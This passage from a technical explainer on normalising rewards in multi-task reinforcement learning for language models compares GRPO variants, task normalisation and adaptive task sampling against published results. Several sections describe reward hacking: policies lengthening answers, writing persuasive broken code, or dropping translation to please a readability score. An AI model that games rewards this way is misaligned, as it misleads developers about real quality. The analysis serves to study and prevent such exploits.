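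Feng and colleagues recommend giving each agent its own mean and standard deviation. For tasks scored by a learned reward model, even a separate mean for each task is too coarse, because the offset can differ between prompts. Subtracting each prompt's own mean removes both the task's offset and the prompt's.

### How per-prompt division inflates small differences

GRPO's divisor evens out the tasks, but it also gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all the answers get the same reward. The table shows this for eight answers with pass/fail rewards. (It uses the sample standard deviation, which divides the sum of squares by 7 rather than 8.)

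| Correct answers | GRPO: each correct answer | GRPO: each wrong answer | No divisor: each correct answer | No divisor: each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 2.47 | −0.35 | 0.88 | −0.13 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.94 | −0.94 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.35 | −2.47 | 0.13 | −0.88 |

A lone success gets a larger advantage than each of four successes even without division, because it is further above the group's average. Dividing by $\sigma_x$ increases the ratio between these advantages from 1.75 to 2.65. Lv and colleagues object that this takes weight away from prompts of medium difficulty, which they consider the most informative because the policy can solve them but not reliably. The only correct answer to a hard problem may be what the policy should learn from, but it could also be a lucky guess or a mistake by the verifier, in which case the policy learns most strongly from a false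 signal.

The problem is more serious with a learned reward model because scores rarely tie. Even when all eight answers are correct, their scores differ slightly, and GRPO rescales them to have a standard deviation of one, which magnifies the differences.

To see how much noise this can add, suppose the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.3 on every prompt. One prompt asks for a difficult proof, and answer quality has a standard deviation of 2. Another asks for the capital of France, and answer quality has a standard deviation of only 0.1 because all the answers are correct. If errors are independent of quality, they make up 2% of the variance in scores on the proof and 90% on the capital question. GRPO gives both prompts equally large advantages. In a batch with equal numbers of each kind, errors would account for 46% of the total squared advantage, compared with 4% if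 GRPO didn't divide by the standard deviation.

Consistent errors accumulate over many prompts, while random ones partly cancel. If the reward model slightly prefers longer answers, length may explain most of the difference in reward between eight correct answers about Paris. The policy then gets a full-sized update towards longer answers on every such prompt, which can lead to reward hacking.

This argument is based on the formula, and the experiments below don't measure the effect with a learned reward model. The effect also doesn't necessarily ruin training. Fu and colleagues saw no reward hacking when they ran GRPO with a learned reward model, though only on general dialogue.

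Implementations add a small constant $\delta$ to $\sigma_x$ to avoid dividing by zero. Increasing it to 0.3 would reduce the advantages on the capital question to about half their full size while leaving those on the proof at 87%. But because the constant is measured in points, it would also shrink advantages more on tasks whose scores are less spread out, leaving task A's at 87% of full size and task B's at 63%.

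### Removing the divisor brings the task imbalance back

Dr. GRPO, a 2025 variant, uses $r-\mu_x$ as the advantage. It also stops dividing each answer's loss by the answer's length, which had given each token in a long answer less weight. With a single task, no longer dividing by $\sigma_x$ restores the natural weighting of easy, medium and hard prompts and avoids magnifying trivial differences in score. In a mixture of tasks, it also restores the four-to-one imbalance between A and B.

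Lv and colleagues measured this trade-off on their nine long-document tasks. They averaged the absolute advantage on each task, then computed the coefficient of variation across tasks (the standard deviation of the nine averages divided by their mean). The coefficient was 0.54 for Dr. GRPO, 0.34 for GRPO and 0.18 for their own form of task normalisation.

GRPO's figure is nonzero because advantages with the same standard deviation can still have different average absolute values. In groups of eight answers with pass/fail rewards, the average absolute advantage is 0.94 when four answers succeed, 0.62 when one does and zero when all eight get the same reward. A task with many very easy or very hard prompts therefore has smaller advantages overall.

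The figure for task normalisation is low mostly because its divisor sets the average squared advantage on every task to about 1, which makes the average absolute advantages similar. The measurement confirms that the rewards were unequal and that the formula corrects this. It doesn't show that the policy learned the tasks more evenly, and Wu and colleagues found large differences in gradients even with normalised rewards.

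### Two ways to measure a task's spread

A task's standard deviation can be computed in two ways, and they can give very different results. The variance of all the rewards on task $t$, pooled together, is

$$\sigma_{t,\text{pooled}}^2=\mathbb{E}_x[\sigma_x^2]+\mathrm{Var}_x[\mu_x].$$

The first term is the average variance within prompts, and the second is the variance of the prompts' average rewards. The policy can learn which answers are better only from differences within a prompt.

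A policy might always solve half the prompts in a task with pass/fail rewards and never solve the rest. The pooled standard deviation is then 0.5, the highest possible for such rewards, but the policy can't learn anything from them because the spread within every prompt is zero.

Lv and colleagues therefore divide by the root mean square of the spreads within prompts,

$$\sigma_{t,\text{within}}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_t}\sum_{x}\sigma_x^2},$$

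where $n_t$ is the number of prompts from task $t$ in the batch. They argue that this tracks the size of the task's gradient, whereas the pooled figure confuses the reward's scale with differences in difficulty.

Now suppose the policy always solves 45% of the prompts, never solves another 45%, and solves the remaining 10% half the time. The pooled standard deviation is still 0.5, so correct answers to the useful prompts get an advantage of 1. The within-prompt standard deviation is only 0.16, so dividing by it instead gives them an advantage of 3.2. This makes up for the shortage of useful prompts by enlarging the update from each one.

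That may be what the developers want if the task is important and the reward is reliable. But it makes the policy depend heavily on a few prompts, some of which may have mixed results only because the verifier is inconsistent. The pooled version gives less influence to a task with little left to learn from.

For learned reward models, the within-prompt standard deviation is also preferable because the pooled one includes each prompt's arbitrary offset, so a task could get smaller updates just because its offsets vary more. In the open reward models that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested, differences between prompts would make the pooled standard deviation 1.2 to 1.7 times the within-prompt one. This would skew the relative update sizes of two tasks at opposite ends of that range by a factor of about 1.35, much less than the original fourfold imbalance.

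Either version needs enough prompts from each task. Only 120 of the roughly 23,000 training examples that Lv and colleagues collected involve summaries, so a batch of 128 prompts would contain fewer than one summary prompt on average. When a batch has a single prompt from a task, the task's within-prompt spread is that prompt's $\sigma_x$, and task normalisation reduces to GRPO. Running averages like PopArt's would avoid this by carrying the statistics over from earlier batches. Drawing the same number of prompts from every task would also avoid it.

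### Results on long documents

*QwenLong-L1.5* (2025), from Alibaba's Tongyi Lab, provides the most direct comparison of the three divisors. The developers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to answer questions about long documents. A rule checked whether each response contained the correct answer, and a language-model judge reviewed those that failed. Balanced sampling drew equal numbers of examples from five task types for every batch. The task normalisation used the pooled standard deviation.

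The gains depend heavily on MRCR, a benchmark that tests whether a model can find the right passage among many similar ones in a long conversation. The last column of the table gives the average over the other five benchmarks.

| Training | Average of six benchmarks | MRCR | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 52.79 | 39.85 | 55.4 |
| GRPO | 56.07 | 40.90 | 59.1 |
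| GRPO with balanced sampling | 56.86 | 51.66 | 57.9 |
| Balanced sampling, batch normalisation | 57.45 | 48.43 | 59.3 |
| Balanced sampling, task normalisation | 58.62 | 53.23 | 59.7 |

The full method beat ordinary GRPO by 2.55 points, but four-fifths of that gain came from MRCR, where most of the improvement was due to balanced sampling. Excluding MRCR, its lead was only 0.6 points.

The MRCR scores fit the theory. MRCR's training task gives partial credit, unlike the pass/fail tasks, so its rewards have a different spread. The score fell when batch normalisation replaced GRPO's per-prompt divisor and recovered when each task got its own divisor. Still, task normalisation beat batch normalisation by only 1.17 points overall, and two of the six benchmarks got worse.

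Chance could explain a difference of that size. One of the benchmarks has 503 questions, so a score of about 44% has a standard error of around two points. If the other benchmarks are about as noisy, the difference between two six-benchmark averages has a standard error of roughly 1.2 points, or somewhat less because both models answer the same questions. Scores would also vary between training runs, and *QwenLong-L1.5* gives only one result for each method.

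The developers also report that task normalisation made training more stable. The randomness of the policy's word choices stayed fairly steady and its answers lengthened more slowly than under ordinary GRPO, where the randomness rose rapidly. The developers attribute this partly to task normalisation's larger divisor, which they say prevents excessive updates. If they used Adam, a uniformly larger divisor would have had little effect, so the change in the relative weights of prompts and tasks is a more likely cause.

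Lv and colleagues tested their method on a Qwen3 model of the same size and the same six benchmarks, using 8,000 training examples. It averaged 63.0, compared with 62.2 for GRPO. Nearly all of the gain came from a 4.5-point rise on CorpusQA, which requires combining information from many documents. The MRCR score fell by 2.0 points, whereas it had risen in the Alibaba experiment. Ordinary GRPO scored slightly higher on each of three tests with documents longer than those used in training.

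The 0.8-point gain also can't be credited to normalisation alone, because the method includes a second step that reweights prompts by difficulty. It multiplies positive advantages by

$$w=e^{\,0.5-\hat p}$$

and negative ones by $1/w$, where $\hat p$ is the estimated share of answers that succeed. For one success in eight, $w$ is 1.45. After this step, a lone success gets 2.55 times the advantage of each of four successes, almost the same as GRPO's ratio of 2.65. The method thus removes GRPO's emphasis on rare successes and then puts most of it back, though with smaller penalties for the failures on hard prompts.

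Lv and colleagues did not report a run with task normalisation and no reweighting. They tested four values of a setting that controls how $\hat p$ is estimated. The average score ranged from 61.3 to 63.0, and two of them scored below ordinary GRPO. Successive versions of the training data had a much larger effect, raising the average from 52.8 to 62.2 with the algorithm held fixed.

A third long-document study found a gain of similar size. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reward Engineering*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on eight datasets for 50 steps. It averaged 57.58 over seven benchmarks with balanced sampling and task normalisation, and 56.05 without them. All seven scores were higher with the two techniques, a more consistent result than in the other two studies. But the scores came from the same pair of trained models, so one unusually good or bad run could have shifted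 them all. The experiment also removed both techniques together, so some of the gain may have come from balanced sampling alone, as it did in the Alibaba results.

### Results on interactive tasks

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRL*, normalise each token's advantage by the mean and standard deviation over all the tokens from its task. They tested this task normalisation on five tasks that require many steps: doing chores in a text-based household, querying a database, searching a knowledge graph, using an operating system and shopping online.

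Computing the mean and standard deviation over tokens gives longer attempts more influence on both. Suppose a successful attempt has 100 tokens with an advantage of 1 each, and a failed one has 900 tokens with an advantage of −1 each. The mean is −0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.6, so the normalised advantage is 3.0 for each token in the successful attempt and −0.33 for each token in the failed one. The two attempts then have the same total weight, whereas before normalisation the failed one had nine times as much.

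The full method solved 65.0% of the tasks on average with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The score fell to 60.7% without cross-policy sampling, in which an older version of the model chooses some of the actions to encourage exploration. A run without task normalisation scored 59.4%, but it is unclear whether that run also left out cross-policy sampling. Task normalisation contributed only 1.3 points if it did, and 5.6 if it didn't. The paper's error margins come from testing each trained model four times, so they don't include variation between training runs.

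A later attempt to reproduce the method suggests that such variation can be large. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Pacing Policy Optimization for Multi-Task Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, used the method to train a 3-billion-parameter model on the same five tasks and got an average of 51.6%, compared with 60.0% in the original paper. They attribute the difference partly to changes in the code and to more limited hardware. The 8.4-point gap is larger than either estimate of what task normalisation contributed.

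Hu and colleagues also object that equal updates don't produce equal progress. In their runs, the policy settled early on nearly fixed behaviour for some tasks while it was still exploring on others. Updates from one group of tasks then disturbed the other. They propose limiting how far each task can move the policy in one update, with a looser limit for tasks on which it is still exploring. This raised the average from 51.6% to 54.3%.

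Normalisation can make this problem worse when rewards are pass/fail. The standard deviation of these rewards is at most 0.5, and it falls to 0.14 as the policy approaches a 98% success rate on every prompt. Without a divisor, the task's updates would shrink as the policy had less left to learn. Dividing by the task's standard deviation makes them about 3.6 times as large as a fixed divisor of 0.5 would, so a nearly solved task keeps competing with unsolved ones.

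### Balanced rewards can still be hacked

None of these studies tested whether normalisation reduces reward hacking when a learned reward model scores a mixture of tasks. Their rewards came mostly from programmed checks, task outcomes or judges that compared answers with a known solution. Their benchmark scores therefore measure how well the policy learned several tasks together, not how much it exploited a faulty reward.

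Dividing by a positive number can't change which answer to a prompt gets the highest reward. In *Beyond Reward Engineering*, for example, the reward for most datasets was the share of words in the correct answer that also appeared in the policy's answer. On a dataset with questions that compared several people or things, a policy could collect this reward by listing every candidate. Under any of the normalisations, that list would still have earned a positive advantage whenever it outscored the other answers. The researchers replaced the reward on that dataset with a language-model judge.

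However, normalisation can change how often a policy uses an exploit, because it changes the reward's strength relative to the KL penalty. In the earlier example of a rare trick that the reward model wrongly scores highly, the optimal policy for raw scores used the trick in 29% of its answers on task A and 0.6% on task B. If developers divided each task's scores by that task's standard deviation and kept the penalty unchanged, the optimal policy would use the trick in about 3% of its answers on both tasks.

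So normalisation would protect task A but somewhat harm task B. That is worthwhile if the two rewards are equally reliable, but not if B's scores are bunched together because the reward model can hardly tell good answers from bad. Most of B's narrow spread would then be error, and task normalisation would enlarge that error fourfold relative to A's scores, much as GRPO enlarges the noise on a single easy prompt.

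The long-document runs could not show this change in the balance between reward and penalty, because all three studies trained without a KL penalty. A direct test would be to train the same policy on chat and coding with one learned reward model, changing only the divisor between runs, and compare the reward on each task with human judgements and hidden unit tests.

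## Can task weights and sampling rates correct the imbalance?

Task weights and sampling rates can compensate for differences in the size of tasks' updates, but they can't make a faulty reward accurate. Developers may still want them after normalising rewards, because tasks also differ in difficulty and gradient size. Several recent methods adjust the task mixture automatically during training. On language models, they have improved the weakest tasks, though an equal mixture with a few corrections gets most of the same benefit. The reinforcement learning experiments all used programmed checks rather than a learned reward model. With a learned model, automatic adjustment could do harm, because it would rely on the same scores that the policy may be exploiting.

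### Two ways to give a task more influence

If task $t$ supplies a share $p_t$ of the answers and developers multiply its loss by a weight $w_t$, the expected update is

$$\sum_t p_t\,w_t\,g_t,$$

where $g_t$ is the task's gradient. A task's influence is therefore roughly its share of the data times its weight times the length of its gradient. On raw scores, task A's gradient is four times as long as task B's. Developers can cancel this by taking 80% of the answers from B, or by sampling both tasks equally and weighting B's loss four times as heavily (1.6 against 0.4). The expected update is the same.

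The noise is not the same. If a single answer from task $t$ contributes noise with variance $s_t^2$, a batch of $n$ answers has a noise variance of

$$\frac1n\sum_t p_t\,w_t^2\,s_t^2.$$

Suppose the noise grows with the spread of the scores, so that $s_t$ is 2 on A and 0.5 on B. The variance is then $1.0/n$ with unequal sampling and $0.64/n$ with unequal weights, so sampling would need 56% more answers for an equally reliable update. But if the rewards are already normalised and the developers want B to count four times as much because it matters more, the noise per answer is equal and weighting would need 36% more answers than sampling. It makes sense to correct a difference in scale with a weight, as normalisation does, and to use sampling for a task that needs more data.

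Corrado and colleagues compared task weights and sampling rates on four simulated navigation tasks of increasing difficulty. To estimate each task's gradient equally well, they needed data in the ratio 1 : 1.5 : 2 : 4. Sampling the harder tasks more often sped up learning. Applying the same adaptive weights to equal amounts of data from each task slowed learning compared with using no weights, partly because the policy learned the easy tasks more slowly and so had less to carry over to the hard ones.

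Sampling a task more often also increases the compute per batch if its answers are long, and if it has few prompts, the model sees each one more often and is more likely to memorise it. Weighting a task adds no compute, but the effect depends on where developers apply the weight. Multiplying a task's reward by four weakens the KL penalty relative to the reward on that task, just as a wider reward scale does, whereas multiplying the whole loss, including the penalty, preserves the balance between them. Under GRPO, normalisation cancels a weight on the reward, so it has no effect.

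### Sampling the weakest task more often

Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task GRPO*, start from the objection that a good average can hide a task that barely improves. They maximise the average reward over $K$ tasks, subject to a limit on the gap between any two:

$$\max_\theta\;\frac1K\sum_t J_t(\theta)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad |J_t(\theta)-J_k(\theta)|\le\varepsilon,$$

where $J_t$ is the average reward on task $t$. With $\varepsilon=0$, the solution is to train only on whichever task currently has the lowest reward. In practice this worked badly, because nearly all the samples went to one task for long stretches while another got almost none.

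The final method therefore also considers whether a task is improving. It gives each task a score $s_t$ and a number $\xi_t$ that determines its share, and updates them at every step:

$$s_t=I_t+\lambda J_t,\qquad \xi_t\leftarrow\xi_t-a\,p_t\Big(s_t-\sum_k p_k s_k\Big),\qquad p_t=\frac{e^{\xi_t}}{\sum_k e^{\xi_k}}.$$

Here $I_t$ is the improvement in the task's training objective after the latest update, $\lambda$ sets how much the reward level counts, and $a$ is a step size. Tasks with low rewards or slow improvement get a larger share.

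Suppose mathematics has an average reward of 0.8 and coding 0.3, each has half the prompts, and neither is improving. With $\lambda=0.2$, their scores are 0.16 and 0.06, and the average is 0.11. Each score is 0.05 from the average, and multiplying this by the task's share of one half gives 0.025. With an exaggerated step size of 10, $\xi$ falls by 0.25 for mathematics and rises by 0.25 for coding, so coding's share goes from 50% to 62%. If coding had improved by 0.1 in the last update, its score would also be 0.16 and the shares would not change.

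A task's actual share of training can still differ from its intended share, because a prompt produces no update under GRPO when all its responses get the same reward, and some tasks have many more such prompts than others. In one run, the method assigned about 80% of the batch to ARC, a set of puzzles about finding the rule behind some examples, but ARC supplied only about 45% of the prompts left after filtering. Ramesh and colleagues fix this by drawing extra prompts until the useful ones match the intended shares, which made each training step about 10% slower.

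In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was trained on mathematics, ARC and science questions. Accuracy on ARC, the weakest task, was 15.0% with ordinary GRPO, 25.0% with DAPO, a variant that discards prompts that produce no update and loosens the clipping, and 37.6% with the new method. On a smaller model with nine tasks, the new method's lowest task accuracy was 46.3%, 6 points higher than DAPO's, but only at a setting of $\lambda$ that lowered average accuracy.

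All these tasks gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format and 0 otherwise, so a lower reward meant worse performance. With a shared reward model, a lower reward would not necessarily mean worse performance, and few prompts would have tied rewards and need replacing.

### Following progress

Other methods give more samples to tasks that produce large advantages, on the theory that the policy has most to learn there. Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PAC*, object that a task can produce large updates without getting any better. (As Wu and colleagues found, sampling in proportion to gradient size doesn't help either.) Their method assigns each task a utility of

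$$u_t=\bar a_t\left(1+\frac{k_t}{\sum_j|k_j|}\right),$$

where $\bar a_t$ is the average absolute advantage over recent steps and $k_t$ is the slope of a straight line fitted to the task's recent average rewards. A task whose reward is rising counts for up to twice its advantages, and one whose reward is falling counts for less.

These estimates are noisy, so the method tracks a mean and an uncertainty for each task's utility. For each slot in the next batch, it draws a random value from each task's distribution and picks the task with the highest draw. This technique, called Thompson sampling, still tries tasks whose utility is uncertain.

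Yu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics, code and logic puzzles, using programmed rewards and three runs per method. Their method averaged 51.7%, compared with 43.5% for random sampling and 48.7% for DUMP, the best of the methods based on advantages alone. Removing the progress term from their method lowered the score more than removing the advantages did.

The whole gain over random sampling came from logic puzzles, where accuracy rose from 64.0% to 88.8%. The average over the mathematics tests was 44.6%, against 45.0% with random sampling, and the code score was 21.8%, against 21.7%. A fixed mixture with more logic puzzles might have done as well, but the experiments did not include one. The 32-billion-parameter model had a smaller gain of 4.4 points, more than half of it from mathematics. Its random-sampling baseline looks odd, because it scored 64.8% on the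 MATH500 test, below the smaller model's 72.7%.

### Methods from games and robot control

Corrado and colleagues developed distributionally robust task sampling for simulated control. Like *Multi-Task GRPO*, it favours tasks that are far from solved, but it measures the distance differently:

$$\text{gap}_t=\frac{J_t^{\text{ref}}-J_t}{J_t^{\text{ref}}-J_t^{\text{rand}}},$$

where $J_t^{\text{ref}}$ is a target reward and $J_t^{\text{rand}}$ is the reward for random behaviour. The sampling shares move gradually towards values proportional to $e^{\eta\,\text{gap}_t}$, with a minimum for every task. A larger $\eta$ concentrates more of the sampling on the widest gaps.

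In tests on six simulated bodies learning to move, only this method learned both of the hardest, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. It took 40–70% of its early samples from the ant, compared with about 30% for the alternatives, none of which made progress on it. A rule that favoured tasks with fast-changing rewards learned the humanoid more slowly than equal sampling did, because it gave fewer samples to tasks where progress was slow. *PAC* could have the same problem with a hard task, although its advantage term should reduce it.

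The formula for the gap may be the most useful part for language models. Adding a constant to all of a task's scores, or multiplying them all by a positive number, leaves the gap unchanged. The reward's offset and scale would therefore not affect the sampling, provided that the reference values came from the same reward model. In RLHF, the starting policy's average score could replace the score for random behaviour, but the target is harder to choose because a learned score, unlike performance on a control task, has no natural maximum.

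*ARS* (2025) presents Adaptive Reward Scaling, which changes the rewards rather than the sampling. The method uses each task's past rewards to rescale new ones so that no task dominates, and it periodically resets the network's weights to prevent overfitting to easy tasks. It did significantly better than its baselines on Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks.

The rescaling resembles task normalisation, and GRPO would cancel it. The resets are harder to transfer, since they suit algorithms that store old experience and can quickly relearn from it. Corrado and colleagues left resets out when they adapted a similar method, because an algorithm that learns only from fresh samples, as PPO and GRPO do, would be starting again. Resetting a language model to random weights would also erase its pretraining.

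### Do fixed weights work as well?

Earlier work also gives reason to doubt that elaborate schemes are worth the trouble. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) compared the plain sum of all task losses with several algorithms that adjust or combine the tasks' gradients. On image tasks and on Meta-World, no algorithm consistently beat the plain sum when the plain sum was used with ordinary regularisation and stabilisation. Training on 50 robot tasks took about 15 hours with the plain sum and more than a week with three of the alternatives. A concurrent study by Xin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion when comparing such algorithms with fixed weights that developers tune in advance.

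This argument does not support using raw rewards, because Kurin and colleagues normalised theirs. They suspect that the plain sum had looked worse in earlier work because researchers hadn't normalised rewards. They also tested ways of combining gradients, not ways of choosing data. Corrado and colleagues later got better results from adaptive sampling than from equal sampling on the same robot tasks, mainly by improving performance on the hardest tasks.

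Ramesh and colleagues ran the closest test on a language model. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on ARC, logic puzzles and the Countdown number game, and tested the parts of their method separately.

| Training | Accuracy on the weakest task |
|---|---|
| GRPO with equal sampling | 30.3% |
| GRPO with adaptive shares | 41.9% |
| DAPO with equal sampling | 52.6% |
| Equal shares, enforced among useful prompts | 54.6% |
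| Adaptive shares, enforced among useful prompts | 58.8% |

Adaptive shares on their own helped the weakest task but lowered average accuracy from 52.0% to 43.9%. Enforced equal shares beat DAPO on average accuracy too, 68.9% to 65.2%. Adapting the enforced shares added 4.2 points on the weakest task, but this gain could be chance, because with 200 test questions per task each accuracy has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The equal shares were also not tuned, and a fixed mixture with more of the harder puzzles might have matched the adaptive shares on that task.

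Adaptive weights have been compared directly with tuned fixed weights only in supervised training. *Adaptive Mutual Distillation for Balanced Multi-Task Post-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) varied the weight on a term that makes a small model imitate another model's outputs. The adaptive weight beat the best fixed one by 0.65 points under one sampling scheme and by 0.03 under a smoother one. It also needed tuning, since two of the four update schedules tested scored below the best fixed weight.

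Changing the mixture in planned stages has done no better. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) found no consistent advantage in moving from easy to hard problems, in either supervised or reinforcement learning. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) compared staged training with a uniform mixture under the same total budget, using programmed rewards, and recommends the uniform mixture as the default. It notes that several studies with results more favourable to staged training did not hold the budget fixed.

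*Actor-Curator* (2026), by contrast, supports adaptive sampling. It trains a second model to choose problems, which beat uniform sampling, with the largest gains on hard benchmarks. However, its main comparison takes each method's best score within 100 steps, which favours methods whose scores fluctuate. On balance, adaptive sampling probably helps when tasks differ greatly in difficulty, but developers who can do a few trial runs may get much of the benefit from a fixed mixture.

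### When the policy is exploiting a task

None of these studies tested an adaptive rule on a task whose reward was being exploited, so the argument below is based on the formulas. Ramesh and colleagues leave the question of tasks without verifiable answers open, and Yu and colleagues expect that noisier signals, such as learned rewards, may require a different measure of progress.

A rule that favours rising rewards would reinforce the exploit. In the earlier example of code with long, confident comments, the rule would count the rising reward as progress and assign more coding prompts, giving the policy more practice at writing such comments. *Manifold Bandits* (McKenzie, Hansen and Wang, 2026) describes a similar feedback loop in ordinary training, where the choice of prompts changes the rewards that guide later choices.

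*PAC*'s advantage term would offer little protection. GRPO's advantages have a standard deviation of one on every prompt, so if the scores are roughly normal, the average absolute advantage is about 0.8 on every task. Only the slope, which depends on the reward scale, would then distinguish the tasks. If A and B both improve by one of their own standard deviations, A's reward rises by 2 points and B's by 0.5, giving utilities of 1.44 and 0.96. With an uncertainty of 0.3 on each, Thompson sampling would take 87% of the next prompts from A. Dividing each task's rewards by a fixed standard deviation before fitting the slopes would prevent this, but it would not prevent the response to the exploit.

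A rule that favours low rewards has a different weakness, which is that it also responds to arbitrary offsets between tasks' scores. Tasks A and B have average scores of 3 and −1, and that difference may be such an offset. With the settings from the worked example, a single update of the *Multi-Task GRPO* rule would raise B's share of the budget from 50% to 98%. If the difference is an offset, further training couldn't remove it, so the rule would keep giving B nearly the whole budget whether or not the model had anything left to learn on B.

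Such a rule would at least move samples away from an exploited task, because the exploit raises the task's reward. That slows the hacking, but the rule also treats the task as solved, so the policy gets less of the training it still needs to do the task properly. The extra samples go to tasks whose scores stay low. If the policy can't raise those scores by doing the tasks better, more attempts give it more chances to find an exploit.

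The gap formula avoids the offset but is vulnerable to outliers if the target is the highest score so far. Suppose the starting policy averaged 1 on task A, the current policy averages 3 and the best answer scored 5, so the gap is 0.5. One overrated answer with a score of 53 would raise the gap to 0.96. With $\eta=4$ and one other task whose gap is still 0.5, A's target share would rise from 50% to 86%. A high percentile of the scores would be a safer target.

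A better safeguard is to set the shares by a measure that the policy isn't trained on, such as hidden unit tests or human comparisons with the starting model. If test results fell while the reward rose, developers would then have reason to pause the task or repair its reward, whereas a rule based on quality alone might add more prompts. Developers can also limit how far any rule can shift the shares. *UI-Mate* (2026), which describes a model that operates graphical interfaces, reserves part of each batch for the ordinary mixture and caps the number of extra tasks from any weak domain. Its sampler departs from the ordinary mixture only when it has reliable results for at least two domains.

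## What changes when several rewards score the same answer?

When developers add several rewards for the same answer, the scales of those rewards affect which answer the policy learns to prefer. With a single reward, rescaling a task's scores changes the size of its updates but never the order of the answers to a prompt. Normalising each reward before adding them makes the order independent of scale. However, it doesn't account for which reward matters most, and policies trained this way have still learned to meet an easy goal, such as a short answer, at the expense of a hard one, such as a correct answer.

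### How rescaling reverses a ranking

Suppose a coding answer earns one reward for the share of unit tests it passes and another from a learned model of helpfulness. Answer P passes 90% of the tests and scores 1.0 for helpfulness. Answer Q passes 40% and scores 1.3. The totals are 1.9 and 1.7, so the policy learns to prefer P. If the helpfulness scores were four times as large, the totals would be 4.9 and 5.6, and the policy would learn to prefer Q, even though the answers and their helpfulness ranking are the same. The scores could be four times as large just because the helpfulness model's annotators were more consistent.

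GRPO doesn't prevent this, because it divides the total by its standard deviation and so shrinks both rewards by the same factor. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, measure a reward's influence by its correlation with the advantage. For uncorrelated rewards and very large groups, this equals

$$\frac{\sigma_k}{\sqrt{\sum_j\sigma_j^2}},$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of reward $k$. If two rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so the policy learns almost entirely from the second reward.

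Dividing the total also hides how much better one answer is than another. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) consider two answers and two pass/fail rewards. If one answer earns nothing, the other gets the same advantage whether it earns one reward or both. Similarly, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) prove in *BalCapRL* that with continuous rewards, GRPO can't distinguish between answers with the same total, however they earned it. That is fine if the developers are indifferent between those answers, but often they added the rewards without deciding what a point of each was worth.

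### Normalising each reward separately

MO-GRPO and GDPO both apply GRPO's per-prompt normalisation to each reward before adding them. For answer $i$ with rewards $r_{k,i}$ and weights $w_k$, they compute

$$A_i=\sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i}-\mathrm{mean}(r_k)}{\mathrm{std}(r_k)}.$$

MO-GRPO sets every weight to 1 and uses $A_i$ as the advantage. GDPO allows other weights and then normalises $A_i$ over the whole batch, so that adding more rewards doesn't enlarge the updates. If the rewards are uncorrelated and equally weighted, each of the $K$ rewards has a correlation of $1/\sqrt K$ with the advantage.

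Here is an invented group of four answers to one coding prompt. The GDPO column leaves out the final batch step, so it also gives the MO-GRPO advantages. That step doesn't change the order of the answers.

| Answer | Tests | Helpfulness | Total | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct but terse | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1.34 | −0.41 |
| Correct and clear | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| Broken but persuasive | 0 | 5 | 5 | 1.34 | 0.41 |
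| Broken and clear | 0 | 3 | 3 | −0.45 | −1.00 |

GRPO reinforces the persuasive broken code most strongly, because the helpfulness scores are spread nearly three times as widely as the test results. GDPO reinforces the correct and clear answer most strongly, and would even if the helpfulness scores were ten times as large. But it still reinforces the persuasive broken code and discourages the terse code that works, because with equal weights, the broken answer's large lead in helpfulness outweighs its failure on the tests.

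Normalising also discards the size of the difference between scores. In a group containing only P and Q, each reward gives one answer a positive advantage and the other an equally large negative one. The two rewards rank P and Q in opposite orders, so the advantages cancel and the policy learns nothing, however far P leads on the tests.

A reward that barely varies causes the opposite problem. Suppose a safety model scores four answers about baking bread at 0.97, 0.98, 0.98 and 0.99. These differences hardly affect GRPO's total, but GDPO enlarges them until they count as much as the differences in helpfulness. Noise in the safety scores can then change which answer ranks highest.

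### What the experiments found

Ichihara and colleagues tested MO-GRPO on translation from English into Japanese, with a learned measure of accuracy (BLEURT) and a readability formula as rewards. Training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO raised its readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered its accuracy score from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model stopped translating and wrote simple English, which the readability formula rated 0.99. GPT-4o-mini preferred the GRPO-trained model's output to the original model's in only 36% of comparisons, compared with 69% for the model trained with MO-GRPO.

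The effect was clearest in translation into Chinese. The original Llama model failed to answer in Chinese 15% of the time. That rate rose to 69% after training with GRPO and fell to 6% with MO-GRPO. But when the researchers changed the readability reward to penalise answers in the wrong language, GRPO's failure rate fell to 1%, and its win rate of 71.5% was close to MO-GRPO's 74.0%. Fixing the reward therefore achieved most of what normalisation did. In another test, dividing the rewards by fixed standard deviations measured beforehand also prevented the hacking, which suggests that balancing the scales matters more than recomputing them for every prompt.

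Only one of Ichihara and colleagues' experiments used a learned reward model for general chat. They combined it with a reward for staying close to the length of a reference answer, which conflicted with the reward model's tendency to score long answers higher. On a Qwen model, GRPO raised the reward model's score from 5.55 to 5.81 but lowered the length reward from 0.42 to 0.36. MO-GRPO ended close to the starting scores, at 5.51 and 0.44. They consider this the right outcome when two important rewards conflict. It avoids improving one reward while worsening the other, but it also means that the policy learned very little.

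Liu and colleagues tested GDPO with programmed rewards. On tool calling, where a model chooses functions and fills in their arguments, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model five times with GDPO and five times with GRPO. The GDPO models averaged 32.8% accuracy and put 80.7% of their answers in the correct format, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for the GRPO models.

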